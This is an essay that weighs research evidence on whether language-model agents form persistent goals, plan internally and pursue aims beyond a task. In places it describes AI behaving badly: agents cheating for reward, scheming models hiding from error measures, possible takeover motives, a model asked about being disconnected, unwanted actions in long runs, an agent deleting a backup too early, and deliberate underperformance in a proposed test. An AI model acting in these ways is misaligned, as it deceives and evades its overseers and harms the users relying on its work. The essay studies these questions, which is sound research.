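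Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, draws a more optimistic conclusion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, he said companies might train on episodes of a week or a month, but not a year. He would expect an agent to learn, by default, to seek reward within the episode, by cheating if necessary. He thinks an agent would need a much longer-term goal to have a reason to take over the world. He grants that deceptive habits from short tasks might carry over to longer ones, and says no argument rules this out.

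An agent can remain competent over longer attempts than those it trained on. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes an agent that trained on attempts of up to 50 turns and then ran with a limit of 100. The extra turns helped most on the hardest tasks and in applications it had never seen. This is evidence that an agent can persist for longer than it did in training, but the agent was still doing the task it had been given, so the result isn't evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

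A goal could outlast the episode because it has no time limit. An agent that wants a program to work may want it to keep working after the reward arrives. The CoinRun agent is a spatial comparison, since it kept running once it could pass through the end wall. A language model can also learn concern for the distant future from human text before reinforcement learning begins, because people often care about it. Shah's default is therefore a reasonable expectation about what reward directly teaches, but a less reliable limit on everything the finished agent might care about.

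### Which findings transfer

Experiments on small agents show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong target. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured both the proxy and the real goal, and found that agents which neglected the real goal were still good at pursuing the proxy. That result doesn't depend on using a small network or a maze, but the form of the agents' motivation does depend on such details, so we can't assume without further evidence that a language model's motivation takes the same form.

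| Finding in small game agents | Does it transfer to language-model agents? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong target | Yes, as a possibility | Training rewards a proxy along with the intended goal, and the two later separate |
| Agents rely on particular clues, such as a corner or a colour | No | It would require similar inputs, network biases and training levels |
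| A small share of exceptions can correct the target | The principle does, but the percentages don't | The reward favours the intended goal in those exceptions |
| The mouse's attraction to cheese or the corner varies with the situation | Unknown | Context-bound motives survive broad training and later reflection |
| The maze network shows no clear route planning | No | It would require similarly limited computation and no written reasoning |
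| Earlier preferences survive later training | Plausibly | Motives learned from text last in the same way as motives learned from reward |
| The CoinRun agent keeps running beyond the end of its training levels | Only as an analogy for the reach claim | A goal without a limit in space behaves like one without a limit in time |

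## What measurements of frontier agents show

Langosco's mouse kept going to the corner, so it made the same mistake in maze after maze. An agent with a fixed but wrong target should usually fail like this, while an agent with conflicting habits may fail differently each time. Researchers can look for this difference by setting the same task many times and comparing the mistakes. They don't need to see inside the model, which matters because outsiders can't inspect most frontier agents.

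Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, bugs to fix in real software, and questions about how a model would act in situations relevant to AI risk. In most of the experiments, each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

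### What the "hot mess" measure counts

Hägele and colleagues divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

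It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

For a single test in the software tasks, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, which is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed after a failed one. Suppose an agent's code passes a particular test in 30% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.7, the squared bias is 0.7² = 0.49 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.21/0.7 = 0.3.

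A model's error-incoherence can rise even when its bias and variance both fall. Suppose an older model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a newer one has 0.01 and 0.04. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.05, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance.

Averaging several answers has the opposite effect. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stays the same. Averaging four answers from the older model in the example would reduce its variance to 0.05 and its error-incoherence to 0.2, making the model look much more coherent without changing its goals.

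### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that, in every task they measured, models' errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were right about as often as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

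Longer reasoning may not be the cause of the incoherence. When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons for unusually long without being told to may be failing to make progress. The question may also matter, even when researchers compare attempts at the same one, because a short argument might support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long argument could plausibly end at any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more whatever the model's goals were.

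The results for model size are mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were about as consistent or slightly less so, but the trend was noisy. The paper's abstract emphasises the settings in which larger models are more incoherent, while Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in a blog post.

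Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Each network learned to predict the next step from the current position, then continued from its own predictions. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue that objective reliably over many steps.

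This experiment is weak evidence about what training with reward produces, because the networks learned by imitation. Each step also depended only on the current position, so a network could follow a rule without comparing routes.

### What the critics dispute

A forum post titled *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects mainly to the word "incoherence". By the paper's definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never errs can be highly incoherent. The post also argues that the smaller networks in the valley experiment had a larger bias because they lacked skill, rather than because they aimed at the wrong place. A scheming model that behaved well during tests would make few errors, so the measure wouldn't expose it.

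One of the paper's researchers replied that the term had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The researcher also pointed out that the study didn't measure whether the errors within a single attempt are related. That measurement would matter more for the single-target claim, since an agent could relentlessly pursue a different wrong goal in each attempt.

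One commenter defended the paper's basic idea by arguing that an AI with a general skill at reaching outcomes but a wrong target should fail consistently, like the CoinRun agent, which reliably ran to the right. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that the AI is confused rather than competently pursuing something else. Another commenter replied that high variance doesn't always mean confusion, because good strategies can be random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player, for example, chooses unpredictably. The first commenter himself called the evidence about much more capable AI extremely weak.

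The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Language models are dynamical systems, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. According to the critique, almost none produce grammatical English either, but training reliably finds ones that do. This seems to show decisively that rarity alone is no reason to expect incoherence, though it doesn't establish how much training is needed to produce a consistent optimiser.

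These findings bear mainly on the single-target claim, and only weakly. Inconsistent answers to a chemistry question are little evidence of whether a model carries a goal from task to task. One of the safety questions, about being disconnected, is more relevant. Claude Sonnet 4 answered it differently on nearly every attempt. A model with a settled wish to keep running, and no reason to hide it, should have been more consistent. This is slight evidence against the reach claim for that model, but what a model says about being switched off may differ from what it would do.

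### Persistence and forgetting

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for very long tasks often kept working at obstacles where earlier models had stopped. This fits Soares's argument that skill at long tasks and persistence go together. The model had also solved at least one hard and novel problem, disproving a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

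The persistence supports one part of the single-target claim, since the model kept aiming at the same outcome within a task. But OpenAI describes the unwanted actions as steps towards the user's goal, so the persistence isn't evidence of a goal that the model pursues in every task. Although a run can last for days or weeks, the persistence doesn't support the reach claim either, because the goal came with the task.

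OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. So at least some of the bad conduct seems to have come from forgetting, which doesn't require a hidden goal opposed to the instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a program without changing its output. If the agent forgets the condition about output, it will still work hard on speed, and it may look as if preserving the output was never one of its goals.

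Forgetting also plays a large part in ordinary failures. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web pages, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't add to the length. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one.

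As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures became the main causes of failure. In one planning error, an agent migrating a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human labels on a pilot set of 40 runs. The results show why better planning would help on long tasks, which is one premise of the planning claim. But they don't show that training for such tasks would produce search, since an agent could avoid the database error with the rule "delete backups last".

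### Maps and plans inside a language model

Researchers can look for planning more directly in open models, because anyone can inspect their internals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal, one square at a time. It made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids.

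The agent did equally well when Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so unlike the maze mouse, it wasn't relying on one part of the map. It also succeeded in every run that required it to fetch a key and open a door on the way.

But the agent was drawn to keys even when they had no use. After Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short, but one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs. Langosco's agent also collected keys it didn't need, but it had learned to do this from reward in one game. Arghal and colleagues suspect that their agent, a language model, had picked up a general association between keys and progress in games.

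This bears on the single-target claim. The key made some routes more attractive but didn't replace the agent's target, since the agent nearly always reached the goal in the test without a door. We would expect this if an association from training competed with the goal in the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the agent's internal activity just before it began to reason and just before it acted, and recovered a rough map of the grid. The probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must have matched the map by chance, though, because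 two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the agent reasoned, and 66.5% of the time using activity from after. It got all of the first five moves right more often using the activity from before the reasoning, but still only 7.3% of the time.

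The probe clearly beat chance, since random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵). But routes often contain straight stretches, and a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would also beat chance. The Sokoban probes, which worked up to 50 steps ahead, are much stronger evidence of a long internal plan.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider map to the next move. The model may still have its plan, since the later steps may be in its written reasoning.

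The researchers also tried to change the agent's behaviour by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Its choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments provide. GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain information about its surroundings and its upcoming moves, but nobody has shown that it compares possible routes or that the plan recovered by the probe guides its actions.

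### When reasoning chooses one step at a time

An agent can reason at length and still choose badly if it judges each action only by how promising it looks at that step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* with questions that an agent had to answer by following links in a database of facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, the agent should go from the film to the director, then to the birthplace and the country. A link from the film to its country of production may look more relevant at first because the question mentions a country.

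The agent searched a part of the database known to contain a route to the answer. The experiment compared three ways of choosing a link: taking the one with the best immediate score, keeping several high-scoring routes open, or looking ahead by simulating what would follow from each choice. As the required routes grew longer, accuracy fell quickly with the first two methods and more slowly with look-ahead.

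Most of the loss in performance came from the first step. Choosing by immediate score often led the agent to links that looked good but went nowhere useful, and it rarely recovered. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start with a correct link, and all three failed when it had to start with a misleading one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that step-by-step choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent scores one door 0.6 and another 0.4. The first door could lead to nothing and the second to a reward of 100, or a million. An agent that looks one step beyond the doors can find the reward, but one that relies on the scores never will. Keeping more routes open doesn't solve the problem, because there can always be enough attractive dead ends to crowd out the right route.

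The proof covers the worst case, and its assumptions permit scores that don't reflect later results. Training can produce scores that do reflect an action's eventual results, and choosing by the average eventual result was enough in most of the games that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise say that reinforcement learning plans in advance by building long-term results into the model. In their view, its weakness is that the agent can't revise an early choice that turns out badly.

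The results support one part of the planning claim, that search is useful on long tasks. With a look-ahead procedure added, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, often beat the much larger GPT-4o reasoning step by step. The results are weaker evidence about whether frontier agents lack search, because the main tests used this small model and today's agents can compare possible futures in their own reasoning.

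### Training that spreads beyond its context

According to shard theory, how widely a reward changes a language model's behaviour depends on which situations count as similar to the rewarded one. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that the change can extend to a very wide range of situations.

In an experiment at OpenAI, researchers added a small amount of conversation data to otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding the model in these conversations for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. They compared it with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning, but without the added data. The model trained with the added data did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and of exploiting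 flaws in the reward.

Two further experiments tested whether the traits spread between subjects. When the special conversations were all about health, the model's conduct also improved on tests unrelated to health. When the researchers left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests. It had therefore learned something more general than good habits for medical conversations.

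This is good evidence against strictly local habits. It fits better with one shard that covers honesty in general, and becomes active whenever the model might mislead someone, than with a separate shard for each topic. Shard theory allows such broad shards, especially in a model that has already learned from human text what honesty looks like in thousands of settings.

The result also contrasts with the experiment by Xi and colleagues, in which skills learned in one environment hardly carried over to the others. General motives may spread more easily than skills, because honesty requires much the same thing in medicine as in engineering, while skill at online shopping depends on knowing the shop's commands. Bad motives can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues compare their finding to earlier work at OpenAI, in which training a model on bad health data made it misbehave in many other areas.

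None of this shows that the model has a single goal, because the researchers rewarded several traits that can conflict. For example, a model that values both honesty and welfare still has to decide how bluntly to tell a patient about a poor prognosis. The result counts against one extreme form of the reply to the single-target claim, but it is consistent with an agent that has a few broad motives.

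### Turner's prediction and the agents of late 2026

In the comments on Soares's 2023 post, Turner predicted that AIs would be able to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goals that carry over between situations. He expected most of their agency to come from programs that repeatedly prompt a model to plan, criticise its plan and act on it. By late 2026, AIs were good enough at long and novel tasks to make the first part of his prediction worth checking.

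*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a series of moves. People can solve all the games, but The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When it could also keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who had completed them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

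These games provide some of the best evidence for the planning claim in frontier agents. Astra kept notes in which it recorded the rules of each game in a compact code of its own and listed, in order, the moves it intended to make. When a further test let it write and run programs, it built models of the games and algorithms to search them. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. Searching a model of the game is planning by any reasonable definition, although the search takes place partly outside the network.

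The results also weaken Turner's expectation about where agency would come from, because much of the ability to form a plan and keep to it now seems to come from the model itself. The surrounding program still matters a lot, as the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% shows. But the better set-up gave Astra access to its earlier reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't describe it as telling the model how to plan.

The games are less informative about the single-target claim. Astra had to find and pursue a new goal in each game, so its planning evidently works for many targets. That fits Christiano's picture of a planner that takes its goal from the task, but it would also fit an agent that always wanted the same thing, such as a high score, and treated each game's goal as a way to get it.

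Success at the games doesn't mean that AIs can do every long task. As ARC Prize points out, the games follow fixed rules and have definite endings. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

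The first part of Turner's prediction has therefore largely come true for tasks with clear goals, but less so for open-ended professional work. Soares can point out that agents became more persistent as they improved at long tasks, as he predicted, and argue that the hardest projects are still to come. Turner can reply that this persistence has so far served whatever goal the user or the game supplied. Both could be right, because an agent can pursue each task persistently without a goal that connects them.

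It is still unknown whether today's agents have such a goal, because none of these studies was designed to find one. Each gave an agent a task and either measured how well the agent did or looked for traces of the task inside it. Almost all of them also stopped when the task ended, so they can't settle the reach claim, even if Shah is right that training episodes won't last longer than weeks or months.

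A more direct test would give one agent many unrelated tasks, such as repairing a program, booking a trip and summarising a report. In each, the agent could bring about the same result outside the task, but only by doing the task less well. The researchers would repeat this with many different results, and would have to make the opportunities look real. If the agent kept doing tasks less well to bring about one particular result, whatever the task, that would be strong evidence against Turner's prediction. If it did so only in certain kinds of task, shard theory would explain its behaviour better.
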